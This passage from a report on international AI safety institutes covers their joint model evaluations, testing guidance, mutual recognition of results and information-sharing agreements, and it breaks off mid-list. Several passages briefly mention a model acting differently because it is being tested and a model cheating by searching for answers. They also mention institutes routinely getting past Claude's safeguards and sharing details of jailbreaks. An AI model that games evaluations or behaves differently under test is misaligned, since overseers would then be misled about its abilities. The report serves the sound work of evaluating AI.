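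### How settings and software faults changed the cybersecurity scores

Britain led the cybersecurity part of the third exercise and ran the tests with Australia and the EU AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) describes the office as contributing technical expertise on general-purpose models. Staff from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the records.

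The agents, Models E and F, tried to find hidden strings of text in practice computer systems. They worked on the 40 Cybench puzzles and 79 easier tasks from the Intercode benchmark. Each agent normally had ten attempts at a task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The institutes then changed one setting at a time, including temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

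| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Intercode to Cybench | By far the largest: in one set of runs, Model E's success rate was about 68% on Intercode and 11% on Cybench, and Model F's was 57% and 8% |
| Temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%; Model F changed little |
| Token limit from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Different instructions | No significant effect overall |
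| Removing one of the agent's tools | No significant effect overall, but the agents used far more tokens |
| Ten attempts instead of five | Little reduction in uncertainty |

The institutes' own summary names the wrong model as sensitive to temperature. The detailed analysis by Seah and colleagues shows repeatedly that Model E was the sensitive one, but their closing recommendations name Model F, and UK AISI repeated this in its public summary. Someone who planned a new test from the summary alone would have been careful about temperature with the wrong model. Partners therefore have good reason to ask for the underlying data even when they trust the people who collected it.

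The number of attempts matters because the agents were inconsistent. Model E had mixed results on 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, and Model F had mixed results on 45. If an agent solves a task half the time and two institutes each let it try once, they will get opposite results half the time, even if their methods are identical. Five attempts per task would have removed most of the avoidable uncertainty.

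Software faults were a more serious problem. A keyword search found signs of them, such as missing files and unavailable services, in 13 percent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 percent of Model F's. Both agents failed one task on all ten attempts. In the case the analysts examined, the agent could not download a file that a person could open in an ordinary browser. In another task, four out of ten attempts failed because the instructions had the wrong file name.

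The keyword search does not prove that the faults caused all these failures. Model F also gave up easily, and Seah and colleagues thought that a more capable model would probably have found another way to solve the tasks. But this is the worst kind of error in a test of dangerous abilities, because it makes a model look less capable than it is. If a second institute runs the same broken task, it will get the same low score and may take the agreement as confirmation. The institutes therefore recommended checking that every task is solvable and considering whether to leave out results from tasks where faults repeatedly stopped the agent.

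### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Sharing a method does not settle who controls it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines this question for twelve African evaluation projects and all ten members of the Network. (Adan also co-wrote the 2024 proposal for three tiers of membership.) The paper has one record for each member in each of the three exercises, 29 in total because the United States was absent from the third.

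For each record they asked two main questions. The first was whether the institute had led the exercise or part of it, had added something new to the design, such as tasks or measures, or had only translated, annotated and analysed. The second was whether it had run the models, either for the main test or for a test of its own. They then gave it one of four roles:

- Lead: the institute led the exercise or one of its parts.
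- Executing: it did not lead, but it ran models.
- Contributing: it did neither, but the documents record some other work.
- Undocumented: the documents record no role. This applies to seven members in the pilot, since the report on it names only the three leaders.

The table gives each institute's role in each exercise. The last column shows when an institute added something new to the design without leading.

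| Institute | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 | Added to the design without leading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Lead | Lead | Lead | – |
| United Kingdom | Lead | Lead | Lead | – |
| United States | Lead | Contributing | Absent | – |
| Japan | Undocumented | Lead | Contributing | – |
| Australia | Undocumented | Executing | Executing | February and July 2025 |
| France | Undocumented | Contributing | Executing | February and July 2025 |
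| South Korea | Undocumented | Contributing | Executing | July 2025 |
| EU AI Office | Undocumented | Contributing | Executing | – |
| Kenya | Undocumented | Contributing | Contributing | July 2025 |
| Canada | Undocumented | Contributing | Contributing | – |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Kenya's role grew over time but never included running models. In the second exercise, its staff reviewed answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the third, they also wrote the ten fraud tasks and helped with the cybersecurity analysis. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them within its own framework. Australia, France and South Korea also helped design the third exercise without leading it, and all three ran models.

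Adan and colleagues distinguish a capacity gap from a control gap. An institute with a capacity gap lacks computers, money or skilled staff, and more resources would help. An institute with a control gap takes part in tests, but others decide what counts as harm, how to score the answers and whether to repeat the test. More resources on the same terms would not close that gap.

They support the distinction with a case from outside the Network. Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study that researchers in Barcelona designed and analysed. The study needed only one ordinary graphics card, so a lack of expensive hardware did not keep the hospitals out of the analysis. Canada, a rich country, has no recorded model runs either, which suggests that wealth is not the whole explanation.

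The evidence for a control gap is less clear in Kenya's case. Adan and colleagues note that the Kenyan institute has a permanent team but, on the public record, no dedicated computing power for evaluations. This might explain why it did not run the models. Funding could provide that computing power, but it would not give Kenya a say in the scoring.

Letting one institute run everything also saves work. In the pilot, three institutes ran the same test separately and then had to track down differences in their software. Singapore later avoided much of this work by running the main tests itself. Adan and colleagues propose instead that each participant lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring, and receive direct access to the models and computing power. Participants would also be free to publish separately and to keep using the tests they had helped build. This would spread control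 more widely, but members would have to work harder to keep their results comparable. As a compromise, the leader could do the main run and other members could do reruns, as Japan and Australia did in the second exercise.

Adan and colleagues also note that the automated judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and they connect this with how little control the speakers' countries had over the tests. They do not claim that one caused the other, and the second exercise does not fit the pattern. In that exercise, the judge did worst in Japanese, although Japan was one of the leaders, and it disagreed with the reviewers in at most 5 percent of Kiswahili cases.

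The study relies on public documents, so it may miss cases where an institute ran a model but the report did not mention it. The documents also cannot show whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models or were happy to leave this to others. Three researchers coded the records and settled their disagreements by discussion, but the documents sometimes conflict. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Japan as a third leader of the July 2025 exercise, while the British summary lists only Singapore and the United Kingdom. If the Australian version is right, Japan led two exercises, not one. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants, which could settle such questions.

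The Australian page also shows that an institute can fill some gaps in its capacity with outside researchers. For the third exercise, Australia drew on researchers from five other organisations, including its national science agency and a university.

### No unreleased models and no fourth exercise

The first two exercises used models that were already public, and the institutes did not report special access to any model in the third. They therefore did not need a developer's permission to share a model with nine governments, or an agreement on who could see confidential information about it. The American and British institutes did test an Anthropic model together in 2024, as Hersey (2024) reported in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*. That test took place before the model's release, but was not part of the Network's exercise.

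The joint tests also had no launch date to meet. The pilot used easy public questions and an open model but still took weeks, longer than some developers have given outside testers. Members did not have to act on what they found. In the second exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes told readers not to treat the results as a judgment on whether a model was unsafe or fit for release. Its members did not practise warning one another about a dangerous result or deciding together what to tell a developer.

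The evidence for comparable methods is better. Members have shown that they can find the causes of conflicting scores when they share code and logs, and that agreeing on software beforehand saves work. They have not tried the harder case, in which one institute has to decide whether to trust a result without seeing everything used to produce it.

Adan and colleagues searched in October 2026 and found no later published exercise, so the United States has not taken part in a published joint test of the Network since February 2025. UK AISI (2026) announced that the members' meeting in Seoul in July 2026 had produced a written guide to good evaluation practice.

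## The 2026 testing guide and the acceptance of other institutes' results

*Best Practice*, the guide that members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished for the Seoul meeting, covers only automated evaluations. In these tests, a program or another AI model grades the answers, so testers can run thousands of questions without reading every reply. The guide is for testers who work outside the company that made the model and use existing question sets. The members chose automated evaluations because new evaluators will probably start with them. They left out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, probing by experts, and trials of whether people do a task better with the model's help. The guide therefore covers much of the British institute's light tier of testing but little of the other two tiers.

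### What an evaluator should do at each stage

An evaluator first writes down the purpose of the test, such as comparing several models or judging whether one could help with cyberattacks. The evaluator then defines the ability to be measured and explains why the chosen questions measure it. For example, a high score on a multiple-choice quiz about computer security shows knowledge but is weak evidence that a model can break into a computer.

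To choose a test, the evaluator surveys public benchmarks and, where possible, reads the questions. If every strong model scores near the top, the test cannot distinguish between them. If the questions have leaked into a model's training data, the score will overstate the model's ability. The evaluator may also need a human score for comparison, because 10 percent could be a poor result on one test and an impressive one on another. Automation may lead testers to drift towards whatever a machine can easily score. The members advise checking the automatic grader against human marks on a sample, which their own joint tests had shown to be necessary.

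Under the Network's guide, testers should score every model's answers in the same way. But they may use different prompts and settings for each model if the aim is to find out what a model can do, because a wording that suits one model may confuse another. Testers call this search for suitable settings capability elicitation.

An evaluator who keeps adjusting a prompt until the score rises may end up with one that works only on those questions. The members therefore recommend three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80 percent of the total for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. The evaluator does not look at the final set until the tuning is over.

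This prevents some falsely high scores but makes the final score less precise. If a model solves 40 of 100 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range to expect on other questions of the same kind, is about 31 to 50 percent. If the evaluator keeps only 25 questions for the final run and the model solves ten, the score is still 40 percent, but the interval widens to about 23 to 59 percent. The members call their percentages a rule of thumb, and evaluators with very large question sets can tune on a smaller share. Two institutes that split the same benchmark separately will report scores on different questions, so partners should agree on the split beforehand.

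The evaluator does small trial runs before the full one. During the run, the evaluator records the model's version, the company serving it, whether its safeguards were on, the prompts, the number of attempts and the exact version of the test code. The evaluator also keeps complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs and the automatic grader's results.

The guide has no separate part on analysis and reporting, and the members placed the interpretation of results outside its scope. Most of their advice on these subjects is about finding errors. Evaluators should report uncertainty and any remark by the model that it might be in a test. They should also read transcripts of failed attempts and look for cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online. If their score is far from the developer's published figure, they should find out why. Comparing the scores is a good way to detect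 a faulty copy of the model, but evaluators lose some of their independence if they stop looking for faults once their score matches the developer's.

### What members agreed in San Diego and what they left open

The guide grew out of the members' meeting in San Diego in December 2025. UK AISI later published eight points of agreement:

1. Evaluators should set clear objectives before they begin.
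2. They should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, at least in principle.
3. They should decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and design the test accordingly.
4. They should check the quality of both the design and the results, even when resources are limited.
5. They should report each evaluation separately.
6. They should make their main findings understandable to non-specialists.
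7. They should make results robust, with uncertainty estimates and realistic test conditions.
8. They should consider different languages and cultures.

The July guide has practical instructions on objectives, repeatable methods, elicitation, quality checks and uncertainty. It has none on separate reports, plain-language findings or multilingual testing. The omission of multilingual testing is surprising, since all three joint tests had included several languages.

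Members had also listed five open questions in San Diego, and the guide settled none of them. Around the time of the Seoul meeting, individual institutes published their own answers, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* and Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026). UK AISI summarised a French contribution on priorities.

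| Open question | July 2026 guide | Individual members' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Should a test start from a theory of how an ability could cause harm? | Mentions such theories as one aid in choosing a test | The EU AI Office wrote a post on the risks that a test addresses |
| What should evaluators with few resources do first? | Leaves the question open | France: decide which decision the result will inform, then start with light tests |
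| What should evaluators share or withhold? | Lists records to keep, but not who may see them | Canada: be open by default and give trusted bodies more detail |
| How flexible should report templates be? | Has no template | Canada: flexible enough for different kinds of test |
| How should evaluators test whole systems, such as a chatbot with its tools and filters? | Covers models only | Singapore: reproduce the conditions in which people will use the system |

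The Canadian answer is the most relevant to institutes that want to rely on one another. The Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes that evaluators should share different information with the public, with trusted bodies such as governments, and with the developer. It lists the Network's members among those that could receive details of successful jailbreaks through secure channels. But the proposal does not cover cases where the developer objects.

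According to Singapore AISI, whole systems will be harder to compare than models. A customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy, for example, so a useful test has to reflect that company's rules. The result is then of little use for judging the same model in a hospital. Singapore AISI still considers shared reporting standards for such tests unfinished. After Seoul, the members planned to write further guidance, particularly on agents.

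### The American draft behind the guide

CAISI published its own draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026, two weeks before the Network published the San Diego list. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described the practices as voluntary and invited comments until 31 March.

The Network's guide and CAISI's draft cover mostly the same topics on choosing and running tests. CAISI's draft also has a part on analysing and reporting results, and it covers agents as well as language models. It is written for a wider audience, including AI developers and organisations that use their products. The Network's guide refers readers to CAISI's draft for more detail at almost every stage. NIST wrote that the "preliminary consensus" in San Diego reflected many of CAISI's efforts.

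Using the draft saved the members work and makes American testers more likely to use the same methods as their partners. But it gives one member a large influence over the common method, because CAISI can revise the draft without a decision by the other nine.

In August 2026, NIST released a draft framework for organisations that want to build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Custom tests may suit each user better, but their scores are harder to compare across countries.

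### Two scores for the same model

Suppose institutes A and B give the same model the same 100 hacking tasks. A could report a success rate of 40 percent and B a rate of 70 percent, and both could be right.

A lets the model try each task once. The model solves 20 tasks every time and another 40 half the time, so A should expect 20 + 20 = 40 successes. B allows three attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them works. For a task the model solves half the time, the chance of at least one success in three independent attempts is 1 − (1/2)³, or 7/8. B should therefore expect 20 + 35 = 55 successes on the same 60 tasks.

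B also gives the model a tool for running code, which lets it solve ten more tasks every time. Finally, B tells the model in the prompt that the exercise is authorised. With A's prompt, the model refuses five tasks that it could otherwise always solve.

| Set-up | Expected successes out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| A's set-up | 40 |
| With three attempts instead of one | 55 |
| With three attempts and the code tool | 65 |
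| With three attempts, the code tool and B's prompt | 70 |

Nobody could work this out from the two percentages alone. But if B discloses the outcome of every attempt, A can calculate B's average success rate for a single attempt, which is 20 + 20 + 10 + 5 = 55 percent. This removes half of the 30-point gap without a new test. B cannot do the reverse calculation with A's results, because A tried each task only once and nobody knows which failures would have become successes on a second or third attempt. Institutes that expect to share results therefore have a reason to run several attempts at each task and keep every outcome.

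The remaining 15 points come from the tool and the prompt. A's logs show the five refusals, so the institutes can distinguish them from tasks the model was unable to do. B's logs show when the model used the tool, but not whether it could have completed those tasks without it. One institute has to rerun them with the other's set-up to find out.

Before anyone compares the two results, each institute needs to disclose:

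- the model's exact version, who served it and whether its safeguards were on;
- the full prompt, the tools and any limits on time or tokens;
- the number of attempts, the outcome of each one and the rule for combining them;
- the tasks, the scoring code and the instructions to any AI judge;
- the logs, including those of failures and refusals.

Institutes also have to state what their percentage describes. Another NIST document, AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the larger population of similar questions. The distinction matters when two scores are close. The Canadian AI Safety Institute calculates that a score of 83 out of 100 is compatible with 74 to 89 percent on similar questions. By the same method, a score of 87 gives about 79 to 92 percent, so the ranges overlap. When two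 institutes have used identical tasks, however, they can learn more by comparing results task by task, because neither had an easier set.

### Why a common method is not enough

Even after full disclosure, A would have no duty to accept B's figure. The guide is advice on how to test, and it contains no promise to send logs to another member and no rule for relying on another member's result. It also leaves prompts and the number of attempts to the evaluator, so A and B could both follow its advice and still report 40 and 70 percent. (Tools are mainly a matter for agent testing, which the guide leaves out.)

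Institute A also answers to its own government. If Institute B missed a dangerous ability, ministers in A's country would want to know why their own institute had not looked for it. A common method makes B's result easier to check, but to accept the result without repeating the test, A would need evidence that B does reliable work and an agreement about which results that evidence covers.

### How measurement laboratories recognise one another

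National laboratories for physical measurement have had such an agreement since 1999. These laboratories maintain their countries' standards for quantities such as mass and voltage, and issue certificates for measuring instruments. The reason was largely commercial. A resolution by the CGPM (1999), the international conference on weights and measures, cited the growing need to show that trade-related measurements were equivalent across countries.

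The agreement's full text is *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), by the International Committee of Weights and Measures (CIPM). Laboratories call the agreement the CIPM MRA.

The laboratories begin with a comparison, in which they all measure the same quantity by a specified procedure. The results yield a reference value and each laboratory's deviation from it, with an uncertainty. Suppose laboratory A's result for a one-kilogram weight is 3 micrograms above the reference value, with an uncertainty of 4, and laboratory B's is 2 below, with an uncertainty of 3. They differ by 5 micrograms. If their errors are independent, the uncertainty of that difference is √(4² + 3²) = 5 micrograms, so the results are consistent. Regional groups can run their own comparisons, and laboratories that take part in both regional and global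 comparisons link the regional results to the global ones.

Each laboratory also needs a quality system, meaning fixed procedures for keeping its work reliable, because one good measurement does not prove that it works carefully all year. The laboratory may ask an accreditation body to assess the system or choose another method of assurance. In both cases, its regional group reviews its claims, and experts from other laboratories may visit.

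The laboratory then declares what it can measure, over what range and with what uncertainty. A joint committee of the regional groups examines the declarations before they enter a public database. Other participants recognise the laboratory's certificates only for the quantities and ranges listed there. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) coordinates the system as a permanent secretariat. In early November 2026 the database, described on the BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities*, held 26,446 declared capabilities and 2,071 comparisons from 263 participants.

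The arrangement works without a treaty and, according to the CIPM text, creates no binding rights or obligations in national or international law. It covers the laboratories but not necessarily the regulators in their countries, and the laboratory that made a measurement remains fully responsible for it. Disputes go first to a technical committee or regional body, then to the CIPM. A laboratory can leave with six months' notice. BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021) puts the original signatories at 38 states and two international organisations. By the end of 2025, BIPM counted institutes from 64 member states and 36 associates, and four international organisations.

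### How well the precedent fits AI

The precedent is attractive to AI safety institutes because it involves no treaty, and their directors can rarely commit a whole government. The institutes have some parts of a similar system but lack several others.

| CIPM arrangement | Nearest equivalent in the Network |
|---|---|
| Regular comparisons with reference values | Three joint tests, without agreed reference values |
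| Reviewed quality systems | A guide, but no announced review of whether members follow it |
| Declared and reviewed capabilities | No published list |
| Public database of results | Separate reports; a shared repository of findings is only at the planning stage |
| A route for settling disputes | None in the founding texts |

AI models are also harder to compare than good metal weights, which change very little on their way from one laboratory to another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that two companies can serve the same AI model with materially different abilities. A provider can also change its settings between two tests. Institutes could use open-weight models for regular comparisons. This would avoid much of the problem, because each institute can download the same file and run it on its own computers.

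They would still need a different kind of reference value, because the average of all institutes' scores could be misleading in a test of dangerous abilities. If eight institutes measure 30 percent and a ninth measures 60 percent with better prompts, the ninth has shown more of what the model can do. The best reference may be the highest score that another institute can reproduce, after both have checked the logs for cheating.

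Unlike a weight, an AI model might also behave differently because it is being tested, even if its answers never mention a test. Several institutes could then agree closely on a score that does not reflect how the model behaves in ordinary use, and comparing more results from the same artificial test would not correct the error.

Lack of access to a model need not prevent an institute from accepting a partner's findings about it. A measurement laboratory can rely on a foreign partner's certificate for an instrument it has never seen, because the partner has shown its competence on other objects. AI institutes could likewise compare their work on open-weight models and then accept a partner's findings on a model that only the partner can test. The partner would still have to be willing and allowed to share those findings.

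The weakness of this approach is that skill in testing last year's open model may not carry over to a new frontier model with different abilities, so the comparisons would have to be frequent. The BIPM's database includes a voltage comparison that runs continuously, one laboratory at a time, and 31 economies have taken part so far. A similar arrangement for AI would let each institute repeat the comparison when it had new staff or methods, without waiting for a Network-wide exercise.

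Measurement laboratories also started with far more experience of one another's work than AI institutes have. The CIPM described their arrangement as a way to extend confidence that already existed, and the first provisional results drew on comparisons going back to about 1988. Laboratories could choose to recognise only one another's measurement standards, without accepting certificates. AI institutes could start with a similar limit and accept findings that a model can do something dangerous before they accept findings that it cannot, because a partner can check a successful attack from its logs, while a failed attack may only mean that the testers missed a method that works.

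## Two-country agreements and the sharing of confidential information

Two governments that trust each other can agree on what to share without waiting for all ten members of the Network to do so. Britain has made separate arrangements with the United States and Canada. The arrangement with the United States began with a memorandum of understanding, a signed but usually non-binding statement of how two bodies intend to cooperate. The arrangement with Canada is based on joint announcements.

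### The UK–US memorandum of April 2024

The British technology secretary and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed the memorandum on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intended to build a shared approach to evaluations, do research together, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also intended to share information "across the breadth of their activities", in accordance with national laws, regulations and contracts.

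The exception for contracts greatly weakens that promise, because an institute's most valuable information comes from developers, which may have required it not to share results.

The joint test is the only item specific enough for an outsider to check, and the institutes completed it in autumn 2024 when they tested Llama-3.1 with Singapore. They had already gone further by sharing results from a pre-release test. The British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and passed the results to the American institute, according to Anthropic's documentation, which the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes. This is a rare documented case of such sharing between institutes. Anthropic disclosed the exchange itself, so it presumably had no objection.

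### Two joint tests of unreleased models

In late 2024 the two institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, each before its public release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarise the results.

The institutes ran their own tests but worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the procedure for Claude. Staff first ran the tests on a small set of practice tasks and checked the results for faults that might make the model seem weaker than it was. They then adjusted the prompts and the software, ran the full set, and gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release.

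The institutes tested both models on biology, cybersecurity and software development. They also tried to get past Claude's safeguards, and both institutes succeeded routinely or in most cases. The table shows the main published scores in percent, each with the best score among the older models tested for comparison.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
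|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 public hacking tasks | US | 32.5 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| Hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | UK | 36 | 29 | 36 | 46 |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 57 | 48 | 48 | 49 |
| Software engineering | UK | 66 | 64 | 50 | 67 |
| General reasoning | UK | 47 | 35 | 57 | 58 |

The two institutes disagreed about how both Claude and o1 compared with older models at hacking. The American institute found Claude slightly behind the best older model and o1 well ahead of it, while the British institute found Claude ahead and o1 behind. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since Claude solved only one task fewer than the best older model in the American test (13 against 14). The tasks also differed, since the British set of 47 included 32 private ones and the published British figure covers only one level of difficulty. o1's lead in the American test came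 partly from three cryptography tasks that no other model solved. A government that had received only one institute's report could have misjudged how the new model compared with older ones.

The comparison scores also seem inconsistent. The upgraded Claude scored 57 percent on the American machine-learning test in November. By December it was one of the older models, yet the best of those scored 49 percent. On the British hacking test, the best comparison score rose from 29 to 46 percent, although the only model added to the comparison group had scored 36 percent. The institutes may have changed their set-up between the tests, or left some models out of some comparisons, so the scores are a poor guide to progress over time.

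The British institute did not publish its biology findings for either model, but it may have shared them with the American institute, since the two interpreted results together. For o1, specialists at four other bodies, including the National Security Agency, also helped the American institute. A partner that sends cybersecurity findings to one institute may want to know which other agencies will read them, which is a practical reason for a rule on onward sharing.

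Both institutes had their own agreements with AI companies, so the two tests show that institutes can work side by side on a confidential model when both have access. Cooperation is harder when one institute has no access and wants to know what its partner found.

### UK–US cooperation since 2025

The two governments signed a wider agreement, the Technology Prosperity Deal, on 18 September 2025. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) describes it as strengthening and refocusing the partnership between the institutes. The full text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, includes the institutes' work as one item in a long list that also covers nuclear energy and quantum computing. The institutes are to work towards best practices in measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models and exchange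 staff.

The item on the institutes omits joint tests and a general exchange of information, both of which were in the 2024 memorandum. The text creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither side to spend money. Either government can end it by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days unless both governments agree on another date.

The memorandum also depends on a trade negotiation, because it takes effect alongside "substantive progress" on a separate economic deal between the two countries. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that talks on the technology deal restarted in February 2026 but that it has been only partly revived. The governments still disagree about Britain's digital services tax and its online safety rules. A dispute about taxing technology companies could therefore delay a staff exchange between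 the two institutes. But the institutes can cooperate without the memorandum, because it leaves existing agreements between the governments unaffected.

The institutes have two written statements of intent. Neither the published summary of the first nor the text of the second promises the British institute access to any model, so the White House broke no published promise when it asked American developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from the British. It dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the UK AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

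### The UK–Canada partnership

Britain and Canada announced their partnership in May 2024, before Canada had set up its institute. According to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), they would arrange secondments, share computing resources and work towards a memorandum of understanding. The UK AISI would also share its priority access to a British public computing facility for joint research.

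Canada and the United Kingdom renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026, while Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was visiting London. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) contain nearly the same text, which prioritises common security standards, better information sharing and wider technical cooperation.

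| | UK–US, 2024 | UK–US, 2025 | UK–Canada, 2024 | UK–Canada, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Share across all activities, subject to laws and contracts | No general promise | Share expertise; exchange information on standards | Regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and methods; secure channels for sensitive reports |
| Staff | Explore exchanges | Exchange talent | Put measures in place for secondments | Explore exchanges |
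| Coordinated tests | At least one, on a public model | None mentioned | None mentioned | Explore |
| Legal force | Summary worded as intentions | Expressly not binding | Announcement of intent | Announcement without binding terms |

The Canadian partnership's plans for exchanging staff have become more tentative. In 2024 the governments said they would put measures in place for secondments, but two years later they were "exploring" exchanges. The renewal does not mention shared computing. In the announcement, the governments list no completed secondment or two-country test. They do mention that in June 2026 they and their Five Eyes partners called on organisations to act on cyber risks from AI.

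Britain and Canada intend to use the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with Australia, New Zealand and the United States, "for sensitive reporting" on AI. This is also the most useful part of the new text, because the channels already exist and the institutes do not have to build a secure system or persuade each other that it is safe. Adan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that institutes with existing intelligence-sharing relationships might be the best group for exchanging methods of testing for national security risks.

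But this solution covers only the four of the Network's ten members that belong to the Five Eyes. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Kenya, France and the EU would need a different arrangement. Secure channels also don't permit an institute to share a result that the developer has forbidden it to pass on.

### Two questions for sorting information

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes a way to decide what the two institutes should give the rest of the Network. It starts with information that would be useful to share, for example because it builds trust or saves other institutes from repeating work. The sharing institute then asks two questions:

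1. Could the information include something sensitive or proprietary, such as a developer's trade secret?
2. If it leaked, could it advance AI capabilities or increase risks to national security?

Each answer is no, unclear or yes, and the pair of answers determines what to do.

| | Leak harmless | Harm from a leak unclear | Leak harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not proprietary | Share | Decide case by case | Withhold |
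| Unclear whether proprietary | Decide case by case | Decide case by case | Withhold |
| Proprietary | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

"Withhold" applies to the Network as a whole and only for now. The institute might still share the information with one trusted ally.

Thurnherr sorts fourteen types of information into three groups. The "no brainers", which the institutes should share by default, are lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluations, standards for managing risk, testing software such as Inspect, and definitions of an AI incident. The "gray area" contains early research results, forecasts of risks and capabilities, detailed test methods, and test results shared after a model's release. "High trust" information includes test results shared before release, access to unreleased models, developers' technical secrets, and detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies.

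Suppose the UK AISI tests whether an unreleased model can break into a power station's control software, and the model completes 12 of the 20 tasks.

An AI safety institute that has tested a model's hacking ability could share its test method with a partner institute. The institute wrote the tasks itself, so they are not a developer's property. But the test includes prompts that bring out the model's full hacking ability, and a criminal could use them too, which puts the method in a gray area. The institute could share a general description freely and withhold the working prompts.

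The next case is sharing the score of 12 out of 20 a month after the model's release. The developer might resent the British institute passing on a detailed result without asking, although less than before the launch. A leak could show attackers what the model is good at, but by then they can try it themselves. Both answers are unclear, so the score is also in the gray area.

If the institute shares the same score a month before the release, a leak could reveal to competitors what the developer is about to launch, or help a rival state close the technological gap. Thurnherr puts such results in the high-trust group, so the British institute would withhold the score from the Network but might share it with one close ally.

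The score moves from one group to another only because of the date, so an institute could agree in advance to review every withheld result on the day the model comes out, without waiting for a partner to ask. However, a partner that wants to warn its power companies needs the score most before the release, when the scheme is most restrictive. Thurnherr asks only at the start whether sharing would be beneficial and does not weigh the size of the benefit against the risk. The answer to the second question is more likely to be "yes" for a dangerous finding, even though other governments have more reason to want it.

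Thurnherr also argues from the interests of the British and American institutes, which hold most of the information. A Kenyan or Japanese official might disagree about what to share. Adan and colleagues list similar information as low-risk, but they adapted their list from a draft of Thurnherr's paper, so it is not independent support.

The scheme is most useful for its first group, which an institute can share without a long discussion. Most test results fall in the gray area, where its only advice to officials is to think carefully. Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are too broad and that finer ones would leave fewer answers unclear.

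### Why developers and governments resist wider sharing

Developers have a commercial reason to object to institutes sharing test results, since a detailed evaluation can reveal how a model works or what it will be able to do at launch. According to Adan and colleagues, a company may be less willing to sign a voluntary testing agreement if it knows that the results will be passed on. An institute therefore has reason to be cautious too. If it upset a developer by sharing one result, it might lose access to the next model, and its partners would then also learn less. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that in Britain only legislation could end this dependence on developers' goodwill.

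Governments worry about security and about their own companies. A test that shows how to get the most out of a model in a cyberattack also helps attackers, and research that makes models more reliable can make them more capable. Thurnherr adds that every further recipient makes a leak more likely. If each partner independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking a document, sharing it with all nine other members instead of one raises the risk of a leak from 1 percent to about 8.6 percent (1 − 0.99⁹).

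Adan and colleagues reply that members could agree on secure procedures for exchanging technical details. In the example, if better handling cut each partner's risk to 0.5 percent, the total for nine partners would fall to about 4.4 percent, which is still more than four times the original risk from a single partner. To bring the total down to 1 percent, each of the nine would have to keep its own risk to about 0.11 percent. Secure procedures therefore make wider sharing safer, but there is still a case for sending the most sensitive material to only one or two partners.

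Agreements that specify who will see a result, for what purpose and for how long may increase developers' trust, because they let a company judge the risk. If an agreement uses a phrase such as "as appropriate" instead, the company has to assume the worst. But encrypting the files will not persuade a company that simply does not want foreign governments to know its plans.

### How financial-intelligence units exchange reports

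Governments already exchange confidential information about private companies' customers. Banks must report suspicious transactions to a national financial-intelligence unit, which analyses the reports for signs of money laundering or terrorist financing. The money often crosses borders, so units need information from one another. Adan and colleagues mention this exchange as a model for AI institutes and credit it to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. The units share information through their own network, the Egmont Group.

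Suppose a unit in country A traces a payment to a bank in country B. It asks B's unit for information and explains why. B's unit replies through a secure channel, and A may use the reply only for the agreed purpose. If A wants to give the information to its police, or to a unit in a third country, it must first get B's consent.

Three of these rules would suit AI institutes:

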